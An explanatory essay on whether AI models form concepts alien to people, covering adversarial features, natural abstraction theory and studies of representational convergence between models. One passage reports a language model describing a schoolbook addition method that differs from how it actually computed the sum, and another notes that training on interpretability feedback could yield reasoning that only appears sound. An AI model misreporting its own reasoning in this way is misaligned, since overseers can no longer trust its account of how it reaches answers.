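Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. If the alterations had only triggered malfunctions, the new networks would have had nothing useful to learn from them. The most striking result is in the last row, where a fixed rule might label every dog "cat". The visible dog would then be a reliable clue to the label during training, but a network that relied on that clue would call dogs cats in the test and do worse than guessing. The network got 43.7% right, so it must have relied heavily on the invisible patterns even though visible ones were available.

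The patterns also do not seem to be specific to one network. Alterations designed to fool one network often fool others trained separately. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the altered photographs, the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by alterations made for the original network.

These results are good evidence that networks use predictive patterns people do not notice, but weaker evidence that people could not understand those patterns. For example, nobody can see whether the even columns of pixels in a photograph are very slightly brighter than the odd ones, but anyone can understand the question, and a computer can answer it. The networks were also far from the last stage of Olah's graph. They made mistakes no person would make, so their brittle features could just as well be the confused concepts of a weak learner.

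The weakest premise of the argument is that models will form concepts people cannot understand if training does not reward understandable ones. Such training would still produce human concepts wherever those predict best, and there are theoretical reasons to think that different learners often form the same concepts. There is a particular reason to expect human concepts in language models, which learn to predict what people write. Developers can also change what training rewards. Ilyas and colleagues suggest that training a network to resist adversarial examples makes it favor the kinds of similarity that people care about. Olah has proposed using interpretability tools to give a model feedback on how it reaches its answers, though he and his co-authors warned that this could produce a model whose reasoning merely looks right when examined with those tools.

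### Signal, noise and artefacts

A pattern can help predict something while revealing little about it. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, accepts that networks are not just memorising noise, but argues that useful patterns may be artefacts that the method of observation introduces. For example, a lens flare in a photograph gives reliable information about the position and brightness of light sources, but the flare is not in the scene itself, and its appearance depends partly on the lens.

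Buckner also gives an example from when he lived in Germany. He used to cycle through a forest where sunlight flickering between the trees would set off a visual migraine, with a jagged arc spreading across his field of vision. He had these migraines nowhere else in the country, so the arc was a perfect sign that he was in that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

A photograph could contain something similar. Suppose people usually photograph birds with long lenses, and those lenses leave a faint trace in the image. The trace would predict the label "bird" in new photographs from the same sources, and a network trained on it would pass the test Ilyas and colleagues used. Someone who discovered the trace would learn about photography but nothing about birds.

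Buckner thinks some non-robust features may be real properties that only an "alien" kind of perception can detect, and he suggests two ways to tell these from artefacts. One is to apply many different learning methods to the same data and see whether the feature keeps appearing. Five network designs learned from the same alterations, which is a start, but similar designs might share the same distortions. Buckner also notes that researchers need to know which design choices produce a feature before they know what to vary. The other test is to intervene and see what changes. Migraine medicine, for example, would remove the arc that a person with a migraine sees when looking at a forest, but leave the forest unchanged. If changing a pattern in a protein made it fold differently in the way a network predicted, the pattern would probably be real. This test is harder to apply to altered photographs,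 because there is usually no fact about what they "really" show beyond what people see in them.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) accepts that some adversarial examples rely on non-robust features, but calls others "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one network's weights and do not directly use any pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, citing adversarial examples built by Preetum Nakkiran from which a new network could not learn to classify normal images. So a network's strange mistake is not enough to show that it has a concept people lack. Researchers also need to show that the pattern behind the mistake predicts something.

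### More cues than a person can weigh

Even if people could notice every pattern a model uses, there might be too many to consider together. Suppose a model has to choose between two answers, and each of many independent cues points to the right one 52% of the time. A majority vote among five cues is right 54% of the time. With 101 cues this rises to 66%, and with 1,001 it reaches 90%. People can keep only a handful of items in mind at once, so someone relying on a few of these cues would do little better than chance, and might conclude that the cues were useless.

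Buckner suggests protein folding as a possible example. Scientists had long used equations to predict the shape a chain of amino acids folds into, with some success. In 2018 the first version of AlphaFold, a neural-network system, beat the best of these methods on 40 of 43 test proteins. Later research suggested that networks may predict folds from "interaction fingerprints" spread along the whole chain. Buckner speculates that these fingerprints, like non-robust features in images, are complex, predictive and hard for people to understand.

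The argument assumes that the cues have no simpler summary, but sometimes they do. Buckner describes what the researcher Gabriel Goh calls an ensemble, a feature in which many weak, brittle cues combine into a strong, robust one. Buckner thinks people might call such a feature a texture if they could recognise it. People already combine cues this way when they recognise a friend by her walk without being able to list the cues. The limit on how much people can hold in mind restricts deliberate reasoning more than perception. If the cues have no simpler summary, the concept is oversized.

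### Other senses and finer categories

A model may also learn from information that human senses do not pick up. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor, and Buckner notes that plumage that looks dull to us might look strikingly patterned to a mate. Something similar can happen with ordinary photographs. Communications of the ACM reports that Haohan Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University filtered high-frequency information (fine detail that varies over very short distances) out of images and found that the networks they tested performed worse. This suggests that the networks had been using detail that people mostly ignore.

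The weakest step in the argument is from what people cannot sense to what they cannot understand, because people can use instruments to study what they cannot sense, as they do with infrared light. A biologist who measured the light that feathers reflect could predict which males female birds will choose without seeing the colour.

More accurate predictions may also need finer categories. Someone who can tell a whippet from a greyhound can predict more about an animal than someone who knows only that it is a dog, and a model that predicted still better might draw distinctions that no breeder has made. But people can often learn finer categories once someone points them out. Olah told 80,000 Hours that he had learned a lot from neural networks about how to classify dogs.

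Greater accuracy also does not always require new categories. A forecaster who predicts tomorrow's temperature to the nearest tenth of a degree uses the same concept as one who predicts it to the nearest degree. Where finer categories are necessary, the main difficulty for people may be remembering them all.

### Addition on a clock face

A network's method can look strange and still have a short explanation. In 2023 Nanda and a different group of colleagues worked out how a small network did modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. The network's "clock" had 113 hours. It turned each number into an angle and added by rotating, using identities from school trigonometry.

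The 12-hour version is easier to follow. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network does not need the angles themselves, only their cosines and sines:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.87 | 0.5 |

The cosine of the sum of two angles is the product of their cosines minus the product of their sines, which here is (0 × −0.87) − (−1 × 0.5) = 0.5. The sine of the sum is the first sine times the second cosine, plus the first cosine times the second sine, which here is (−1 × −0.87) + (0 × 0.5) = 0.87. The only hour with that cosine and sine is 2, at 60°.

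The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. On the 12-hour clock, the right answer, 2, gets a score of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1. On a clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer are only about 3 degrees away and score 0.998, almost as high as the right answer. The network widens this gap by using several clocks on which the hours are different distances apart. If each step is 30 times as large, for example, it covers about 96 degrees, and the neighbours score about −0.1. The right answer scores 1 on every clock, so it has clearly the highest total when the network adds the scores together.

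Nobody teaches children to add this way, and the method would not be apparent from a list of the network's weights. But anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow every step, and the researchers checked their account by removing parts of the computation. The example shows that people can understand a method unlike their own. It is limited evidence about large models, because the network was tiny, it did only one thing, and mathematicians already had the concepts needed to describe it. One suggestion in the discussion of Olah's graph is that exact inputs such as numbers lend themselves to clean methods, whereas an image network needs many of its weights just to turn pixels into anything meaningful.

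In 2025 Anthropic's researchers examined how its language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths, one that estimated the size of the answer and another that used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1 and then add the tens. That description probably came from what people write about arithmetic, and a person who relied on it would not have learned how the model did the sum.

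Both paths are easy to understand once someone has found them, but they are hard to find. In Anthropic's early days, Olah studied how language models do arithmetic by looking only at arithmetic problems, and quickly found patterns that seemed to explain it. The explanation failed when he looked at the full range of the models' training text, because the components he thought he understood were often mainly doing something else.

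## The natural abstractions argument that different minds converge

Training rewards a model for predicting well, whether or not people can follow its methods, but the model and people are predicting the same world. If that world has only a limited number of good summaries, very different learners might end up with the same ones. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), calls this idea the natural abstraction hypothesis. An abstraction in his sense is a summary of a system that drops most of the detail and keeps what helps to predict other things. It is natural if we should expect many different learners to arrive at it.

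If a strong form of the hypothesis is true, a model that outperforms people will mostly use concepts that people already have or could learn. But the hypothesis combines several claims, and someone could accept one and reject the rest.

### What the hypothesis claims

One claim, about the world alone, is that a few variables capture nearly everything about a system that matters far away from it. A turning gear has an enormous number of atoms, but the rest of the machine responds to little more than its angle and speed. The jiggling of any single atom is lost in noise before it can affect anything a metre away. Likewise, a mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is moving, but not how each hair moves.

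Wentworth's early telephone theorem gives the argument some mathematical support. Suppose information passes along a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the first stage can't increase or fall below zero, so it must level off. What remains then passes from stage to stage almost without loss. A sealed box of gas, for example, soon loses any trace of where each molecule started, but it keeps its total energy.

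The gas also suggests why a superhuman learner might need the same summaries as people. Suppose someone wants to predict the velocity of one molecule an hour from now. The total energy gives a spread of likely velocities. Because small errors grow each time molecules collide, a much cleverer predictor could not do noticeably better without near-perfect measurements of every molecule and enough computing power to follow every collision. Nobody has shown that better predictions about trees or diseases would also require an exact simulation. Better predictions of protein folding did not, since AlphaFold beat the best earlier methods without simulating every atom.

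A separate claim is that many kinds of learner find these summaries. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 interview on the podcast AXRP, Wentworth says that abstraction is mostly about the structure of the world, and he treats how a learner organises itself internally as a separate question. It is therefore a substantial claim that the learner's organisation comes to reflect the world's. He expects this to happen because learners are much smaller than the world and have to throw most of its detail away, and most ways of doing so would lose something important.

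He also thinks the set of natural abstractions is roughly discrete. A gear's speed and its temperature are both natural abstractions, but the speed squared times the temperature is not, even though anyone who knew the other two could calculate it. If learners could choose freely among such combinations, each might settle on a slightly different one, so their concepts would not quite match.

The hypothesis also requires human concepts to be among the natural ones. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly narrowed down the possible meanings before they hear the word. There are about a million ways to divide twenty objects into those a word applies to and those it doesn't, and each labelled example rules out only half of those remaining. After three examples, a child with no preferences would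 still have about 131,000 to choose from. Children evidently favour a few groupings from the start, and these are mostly the ones adults use. But children and adults both have human brains, so this is evidence that people converge with one another and only weak evidence about other learners.

### The two conditions for a natural latent

A latent is a quantity that a learner doesn't observe directly but uses to explain its observations, as a coin's bias explains why the coin keeps landing heads. The best-developed mathematical version of Wentworth's idea concerns natural latents, which are latents that meet two conditions.

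*Natural Latents: The Concepts* introduces natural latents with an art project. Alice draws random green and purple lines on a sheet of paper. She copies the picture, erases the purple lines from the copy and sends it to Bob, who adds random purple lines of his own. The two pictures now have the same green lines and unrelated purple ones.

The first condition, mediation, is that the parts of a system are independent of one another given the latent. The green lines mediate between the two pictures because someone who knows them learns nothing more about Bob's picture by looking at Alice's. The second condition, redundancy, is that one can recover the latent from the parts that remain after dropping any one of them. With only two parts, each must be enough by itself, and either picture is enough to work out the green lines. Wentworth and Lorell require each part to be enough by itself even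 when there are more than two.

Many latents meet only one of the two conditions. Alice's whole picture mediates because it includes the green lines, but nobody could work out her purple lines from Bob's picture. The number of green lines is easy to recover from either picture, but it does not mediate, because the pictures also share the positions of those lines.

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem is that a mediating latent determines any redundant latent. In the exact case with two parts, A and B, the proof takes a few lines. Let L be a latent that mediates between A and B, and let R be a quantity that one can compute from either part, so that R = f(A) = g(B). Suppose R takes countably many values.

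1. Fix any value of L, and let p be the probability, given that value, that R equals some particular r.
2. A and B are independent given L, so the probability that f(A) = r and g(B) = r is p × p.
3. But f(A) and g(B) are always equal, so the probability that both equal r is simply p.
4. Therefore p = p², which is true only if p is 0 or 1.

Given the value of L, then, each possible value of R has probability 0 or 1. These probabilities add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1, and L determines R.

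In the art project, Alice's whole picture determines the green lines, and the green lines determine how many there are. A natural latent is therefore the smallest latent that mediates and the largest that is redundant. If two learners each have a natural latent for the same two parts, each latent determines the other, so the two latents carry the same information.

### Two batches of coin flips

Real cases are rarely this exact. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of Carol, who flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times. The bias is the probability of heads, and at first she considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The bias mediates exactly between the batches, because once someone knows it, the first batch gives no further help in predicting the second.

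The bias is only approximately redundant. If the bias is p, the share of heads in a batch of 1,000 flips has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/1000), which is about 0.016 for a fair coin. One batch might come out 61.2% heads and the other 59.5%. Either batch shows that the bias is about 0.6, but neither determines its third decimal place.

Wentworth and Lorell therefore work with a coarser quantity, the median of a batch, which amounts to asking which side came up more often. Two batches nearly always agree about this unless the coin is close to fair:

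| Bias towards heads | One standard error in each batch | Chance that the batches have different majorities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.016 | 50% |
| 0.52 | 0.016 | 18% |
| 0.55 | 0.016 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 0.015 | Less than one in a billion |

One bit is the uncertainty in a single toss of a fair coin. Someone who sees only Carol's second batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which side came up more often in the first. Most of it comes from coins with a bias between about 0.47 and 0.53, which make up only 6% of the possibilities. The approximate version of the theorem adds up the errors in the conditions, counting the redundancy error (here 0.058 bits) twice, so any latent that mediates exactly between the batches leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first.

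If Carol treats each flip as a separate part, redundancy fails badly, because a single flip reveals very little about the bias. The proven error bound also grows with the number of parts, so Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks.

### Two learners who make the same predictions

Two theories can make exactly the same testable predictions while having entirely different internal structures, a problem Wentworth and Lorell trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. They use the theorem to address it, asking when one learner can be sure that its latents are a function of another's.

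The theorem assumes that two learners, Alice and Bob, are both Bayesian, so each has a probability model of the world and updates it by the rules of probability. They agree on how to divide what they observe into two things, and their models assign the same probabilities to those things, though the models may differ in every other way. Each learner's latents mediate between the two things, which means the latents fully explain whatever the things have in common. Under these assumptions, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

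The "if" half follows directly from the theorem above, since Alice's latent is redundant and Bob's mediates. For the "only if" half, Bob can use the first observation itself as his latent. It mediates trivially, because once he knows it, he can learn nothing more about it from the second. He could also use the second observation. So if Alice's latent has to be a function of whatever Bob picks, it has to be a function of each observation alone, which is the redundancy condition.

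The theorem explains why some concepts that sound alien are harmless. Suppose a bag contains gems that are all green or all blue, and someone will examine one gem before the date in the definition of grue and another after it. A person who thinks in grue and bleen, but has the same expectations as everyone else, would describe a green bag as one whose first gem is grue and whose second is bleen. Her description picks out the same bags as "green". Someone who expected both gems to be grue would make a different prediction about the second, so the theorem would not apply to her.

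Often there is no natural latent. An exact one exists only if some quantity can be worked out from either part alone and the parts are otherwise unrelated. The heights of fathers and sons are related, but no fact about one height determines any fact about the other. One researcher might explain the relationship by shared genes and another by shared diet, and neither could be certain that the other's latent determined theirs.

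Wentworth and Lorell also argue informally that learners will tend to represent natural latents when they exist. A system that can use only a limited amount of information to make its predictions should favour the smallest latent that mediates, and a system that must not depend on any single input should favour information that appears in all of them. Natural latents have both properties. This argument is plausible but much weaker than the theorem, and the claim about many kinds of learner depends on it.

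### What a stronger learner might have besides

If a human concept is a natural latent and a model's latents meet the assumptions, the model's latents determine the human concept, but human latents need not determine the model's. People can be sure of translating a model's latent into their own only if that latent is natural and human latents account for everything the two observations have in common. When a model predicts better than people, there is good reason to doubt that human latents account for all of it.

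Suppose a model can predict patients' blood tests from photographs of their eyes, using a pattern that shows up in both and that no doctor knows about. The photographs and blood tests are still related after accounting for everything doctors know, so the doctors' concepts do not mediate between them. The model's pattern could be a natural latent without being a function of any concept doctors have. The pattern might be easy to teach to doctors, but we can't tell from the theorem.

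The doctors and the model also make different predictions about photographs and tests taken together, which breaks the assumption that both make the same predictions. But that assumption only has to hold for the pair of things in question, so a model and a doctor could disagree about medicine and still have equivalent latents for chairs.

Part of the result can hold even when learners' predictions differ. If readings from the two ends of a sealed tank of gas always imply the same temperature, any accurate learner will predict that they do, however much else it knows. Temperature is then redundant in that learner's model too, so any latent that mediates between the two ends must determine it. A superhuman model therefore probably has the information in the most reliable human concepts, but it may well have other concepts too.

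### Information is not the same as understanding

Critics who checked Wentworth's earlier proofs in detail raised several problems, and he accepted most of them. The most important for alien concepts is that the results cover how much information a latent contains, not how a learner stores it. Some functions are easy to compute and reversible in principle, but practically impossible to reverse. If someone scrambles a message with one of these functions, the scrambled version still determines the original, so the two are equivalent in information theory even though nobody could read the scrambled one. Two learners could likewise have latents that determine each other but no practical way to translate between them.

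*Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (2026) similarly argues that information theory in general can describe what a representation preserves, but not the relationships and operations a learner needs to combine concepts and reason with them. Wentworth agreed completely with the critics and said that the representation of abstractions had become his main line of work.

The 2025 theorem does not close this gap. Bob can use the first observation as his latent, so a camera that stores a photograph of a dog would qualify. The photograph determines whether there is a dog in it, but the camera has no concept of a dog. To show that a model shares a human concept, researchers have to show that it has worked out the relevant information and uses it, as they did for the Golden Gate Bridge feature. Wentworth and Lorell describe their result as ensuring translatability "in principle", and say that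 the learners still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

Sam Eisenstat's condensation is a rival theory that focuses more on how information is organised, though according to *Condensation* its goals and methods resemble those of Wentworth's work. *Condensation and Relevance* compares one of its central ideas to a library's card catalogue, which shows a reader which books to fetch for a particular purpose. According to *Elementary Condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that a body of data has a correct set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on them. But the theory also assumes that the learners agree on some given variables, so it leaves open a similar question about learners who observe or predict more than people do.

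### Choosing the parts

The critics also objected that natural latents depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles are either both about ten metres to the left of a mark or both about ten metres to the right. Each particle's exact position also varies a little at random, following the same bell curve. If the parts are the two positions, the side the particles are on is a natural latent, because either position reveals it and the remaining variations in the two positions are unrelated.

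But a physicist might describe the same pair by their midpoint and the distance between them. The midpoint determines the side, but the distance is independent of both. The natural latent is lost under this description, although the physical situation is the same and both descriptions are common in physics.

Wentworth replied that there is a strongly preferred way to divide the universe into variables, because causes act locally. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that combine the states of five distant patches of space, and that a learner doesn't sense them in that form. The critics were not convinced, because the midpoint of a set of particles is a reasonable variable that combines distant things. Locality probably does rule out most strange divisions, but nobody has a rule that picks out the right one in every case. Wentworth and Lorell avoid the issue by assuming that the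 two learners agree on the parts.

Another objection was that the early theorems applied only in infinite limits. The telephone theorem describes what remains after information has travelled indefinitely far, but a gear's speed matters a few feet away and not in another galaxy. Almost everything people have words for also matters only over a limited range. Wentworth accepted this and later said that finite cases had been harder than he expected. The 2025 paper largely answers the objection, because its theorems apply to finite parts and specify how much error to allow.

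The critics also worried that there had been no major experiments nearly two years after Wentworth announced a project to test the hypothesis. He replied that he had run small ones and was more interested in finding the right theory than in proving it to others. Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* estimates that the area has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers. Most of the evidence about convergence comes from other researchers, who compare networks with one another and with people.

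### Goals, senses and scale

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues that when learners share abstractions, it is almost entirely because the learners are similar. A system with a black-and-white camera, for example, will not form a concept of blue. Another of the post's examples is a game on a six-by-six grid of black and white squares, in which a player moves a cursor and flips the colour of squares. One player scores for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the outer rim white and the inner four-by-four block black.

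If both players have to use short programs, the first will probably develop concepts of the top and bottom halves, and the second will develop concepts of the rim and the middle. They see the same grid and have the same abilities, so the difference comes entirely from their goals. A player with unlimited memory might not use either pair of concepts, because it could store a separate instruction for each of the 36 squares.

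Wentworth replied in the comments that learners need to be fairly general and capable to converge, but don't need similar senses or goals. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but these became useful concepts as human abilities grew. A narrow player of the grid game will use only some of the natural abstractions available to it, while a general agent needs nearly all of them because it may have to do almost anything. He accepted that a system with vast amounts of computation or data could do without abstractions, but said that reasoning that is "both cheap and correct" uses the natural ones. Another commenter pointed out that if the two players shared a board, each would need the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

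Wentworth gives a similar answer about agents with odd goals. Suppose an agent cares only about where one gas molecule will be in an hour. It would still do best to track temperature, pressure and volume, because collisions will have wiped out the information in everything else it could feasibly measure. If it cares about the tenth significant digit of the molecule's position, no summary will help. But he agrees that what an agent can observe affects which summaries are available to it. His argument relies on general agents building instruments and not knowing their future goals in detail. A player who learns how to win a game only near its end has reason to keep track of anything that might matter.

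The same reasoning answers much of the worry about scale. Suppose a bee is shut in one of two rooms. Its exact position helps predict where it will be a second from now. For predicting where it will be in an hour, only the room matters, and by tomorrow even the room may not help, because somebody may have opened the door. The most useful summary depends on how far ahead one wants to predict, but any learner predicting an hour ahead does best to remember the room, whatever its purposes.

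Size works the same way. The temperature inferred from the energy of N gas molecules is typically off by a fraction of about √(2/(3N)), which is 82% for one molecule and 0.08% for a million. Temperature would therefore be of little use to a creature that dealt with molecules one at a time, but very useful to one that dealt with them by the million. Scale affects which natural abstractions a learner needs, but it doesn't make them arbitrary.

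Wentworth said that if capable, general learners with different goals and constraints failed to converge, this would be strong evidence against the hypothesis. The hypothesis is therefore testable, but "capable" and "general" are loose enough terms that a defender could explain away many failures to converge. Because it applies to capable learners, it is also less reassuring about current models, which may have superhuman abilities in some areas and odd gaps in others.

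Whether learners converge by default or only with effort also matters. *Abstractions are not Natural* gives the example of honeybees, which dance to tell other bees where to find nectar. People can understand the dances, which seems to support Wentworth, but this took researchers years of study, and they succeeded because they wanted to understand bees. Before that, people had no names for the distinctions in the dance.

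Wentworth expects that people could learn most of the concepts AI systems use, much as someone who has never seen snow acquires the concept soon after arriving somewhere snowy. He thinks that general intelligences, including people, can pick up practically any natural abstraction once they need it. He makes an exception for systems running on enough hardware to use abstractions that do not fit in a human brain. He therefore leaves room for concepts that are too large for people, but very little for concepts that people can't learn for other reasons. The theorems do not settle this, because they are about whether one learner's latents determine another's, and a person may have to learn a concept that none of their existing latents determine.

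## Evidence on whether models and people share concepts

If capable learners tend to arrive at the same abstractions, networks trained separately by different teams should represent the same things in similar ways, and so should human brains. Researchers have tested both predictions. To compare two networks, they give both the same inputs and compare which inputs produce similar activations in each network and which produce dissimilar ones. They can't compare the activations number by number, because one network may have 768 numbers in a layer and another 4,096, and the third neuron in one doesn't correspond to the third neuron in the other.

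### Two ways to score similarity

Suppose two models each represent six words by a single number:

| | Dog | Wolf | Car | Truck | Oak | Pine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Model B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

One measure is nearest-neighbour overlap. For each input, researchers list the k closest inputs in each model, calculate the share that appears in both lists, and average over all the inputs. With k = 1, the nearest neighbour of "dog" is "wolf" in both models, and the other five words also have the same nearest neighbour in both, so the overlap is 1, the highest possible score.

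Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two models using every pair of inputs. For each model, researchers make a table of how similar its representations of each pair of inputs are, adjusted so that every row and column averages zero. They multiply each entry in one table by the matching entry in the other, add the products, and divide by the sizes of both tables, where a table's size is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result is between 0 and 1, and it is 1 if the tables are identical apart from scale.

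When each model gives each input only one number, CKA equals the square of the correlation between the models. After subtracting the average, 10.5, from every number, the products of A's and B's numbers for each word add up to 201.5, and the squares add up to 401.5 for each model. The correlation is therefore 201.5/401.5, or about 0.5, and CKA is about 0.25. Both models group the words the same way, but A puts the vehicles between the animals and the trees, while B puts the animals in the middle.

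Unrelated models also get scores above zero. Randomly shuffling model B's numbers among the words would give an average overlap of k/(n − 1) for n inputs, which is 0.2 here. The average CKA would also be 0.2, so the score of 0.25 is barely better than chance. The chance level of the overlap shrinks with more inputs and doesn't depend on the models. The chance level of CKA is the effective dimension of the representations (roughly, the number of directions along which the inputs vary substantially) divided by n − 1. On 1,024 inputs, two unrelated models would score about 0.01 if their effective dimension were 10, but about 0.29 if it were 300.

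### The Platonic hypothesis and the correction for chance

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. Huh and colleagues compare pictures and text to shadows of the same world, and they expect larger models, trained on more varied data and tasks, to come closer to representing that world.

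Their main evidence came from captioned images. Researchers give a vision model the images and a language model the captions, then check whether each item has the same neighbours in both models. The overlap rises as the language model becomes more capable, which is surprising if the models share only their subject matter.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that larger models can look more similar for two reasons unrelated to what they learned. They tend to have wider layers, which raises the chance level of centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two models' representations are. They also tend to have more layers, and researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 comparisons, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model give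 768, which makes a high top score more likely to occur by chance.

To correct the score, they shuffle the captions so that images no longer match their captions, then recompute the whole score, including the search for the best layers. They repeat this many times to see what scores arise by chance, and set a threshold at the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. The calibrated score is the real score minus the threshold, divided by 1 minus the threshold. If the real score is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.4, the calibrated score is 0.1/0.6, or about 0.17. Real scores below the threshold count as zero.

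Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with captions and the ten nearest neighbours of each. For each measure, they calculated how closely the score followed the capability of the language model:

| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | Correlation with capability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, another global measure | 0.89 | 0.39 |
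| Nearest-neighbour overlap | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

They conclude that models are converging on which inputs are neighbours, but not on how far apart the inputs are, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student. It is a weaker claim than the Platonic one, since models that agreed on all distances would also agree on neighbours. The correlations measure how steadily similarity rises with capability, not how similar the models are, so models could follow the trend closely and still share few neighbours.

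### Whether the correction removed a real trend

In *From Plato to Aristotle*, a reply from October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues argue that the correction itself can make the trend in CKA disappear. They found that the threshold closely follows the highest chance level among the pairs of layers, and the pair with that level need not be the one that produced the real score. Suppose a small language model scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.40, which gives a calibrated score of 0.17. A larger model might score higher, at 0.60, but if one of its layers has a very high effective dimension and pushes the threshold up to 0.55, its calibrated score is lower, at 0.11.

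They tested this on four families of language models, each compared with 17 vision models. The trend is the rank correlation between the size of the language model and its highest CKA score:

| Family | Trend in raw CKA | Trend in calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Calibration removed or reversed the trend in the families whose threshold grew at least as fast as their raw score. The trend remained in Pythia, whose raw score grew faster than its threshold. When Shi and colleagues compared the models at one layer chosen in advance, either the middle or the last one, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families.

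This is a good reason to doubt that global convergence has disappeared, but weak evidence that it exists. Two of the families had only three models each, too few for any trend to be statistically significant. Shi and colleagues had predicted that correcting each pair of layers separately before taking the highest score would not reverse the LLaMA-1 trend, but it did. The trends can also depend on how the activations are scaled, a technical choice that has nothing to do with concepts. At the middle layer, BLOOMZ models showed rising trends of 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. A simpler scaling method changed these to −1.00 and −0.92, so this choice can reverse even the rise in neighbour overlap, which both sides accept.

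*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the main divide is between relations and distances, rather than between local and global structure. For each model, its global measure links all the inputs into a single network with the shortest possible total length, then counts how many links two models share. In the six-word example, model A's links are dog–wolf, wolf–car, car–truck, truck–oak and oak–pine, and model B shares three of the five. The paper finds that agreement on links generally grows with capability, even after calibration, but that this trend weakens when the lengths of the links must also match.

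All three shared links in the example join nearest neighbours, and the models disagree about how the groups connect. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links in real models also joined nearest neighbours. Models shared the remaining links more often than chance would predict, but larger models did not clearly share more of them. The measure is therefore mostly another way of counting shared neighbours.

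### How fine the agreement is

Neighbour overlap depends on how many inputs are in the collection. Among 256 photographs, the nearest neighbour of a husky may be any other dog, while among a million it may be another husky on snow at the same angle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that as collections grow to as many as 15 million images, the vision model and the language model each find a better match for a given image, but these matches are often no longer the same.

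Shi and colleagues measured this by enlarging a collection of captioned photographs from 256 to 16,384 while always comparing the ten nearest neighbours. The typical trends they report imply that the overlap would fall to these shares of its starting value:

| Models compared | Share of the overlap that remains |
|---|---|
| The same language model trained twice from different random starts | 96% |
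| Two different vision models | 42% |
| A vision model and a language model | 9% |
| Chance | 1.6% |

For vision and language models, the typical overlap fell from 0.091 in the small collection to 0.0085 in the larger one, or about one shared neighbour for every twelve photographs. That is still about 14 times the chance level, compared with a little over twice chance in the small collection. When Shi and colleagues increased the number of neighbours in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed roughly stable. The models therefore agree reliably, though far from completely, about broad groups of similar things, and much less about which members of a group are most alike.

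Two networks can learn the same thing and still show low agreement between their representations. Shi and colleagues trained pairs of very simple networks to compress data and reconstruct it, starting from different random weights. Even with unlimited data, none of 500 pairs came within 0.01 of a perfect score on CKA, a measure of similarity between representations, and none met the preset standard for agreeing on which examples were neighbours. One half of such a network can stretch or skew the representation in any reversible way, as long as the other half undoes the change. Adding a small penalty for large weights, a common practice, removed this freedom, and pairs trained on at least 4,096 examples then agreed reliably. In more realistic image classifiers trained on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs agreed on neighbours without the penalty, which Shi and colleagues had not expected.

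Some of the better evidence that models share something like concepts comes from *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on vision and language models and compared the resulting features. These sparse features usually matched better across models than the raw activations did, so networks may share more than a comparison of their activations shows. They propose that models agree on which attributes an object has but differ in how much weight they give each attribute and which directions they use for it. If so, two models would often agree about which objects are close together, because those objects share many attributes, but not about exact distances.

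### Agreement without learning

Models could also represent a question similarly but answer it differently. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness to 14 language models, with two larger ones as a check. They divided each model's layers at the point where a probe could first predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, and it fell by more than 0.4 for 89 of the 91 pairs of models.

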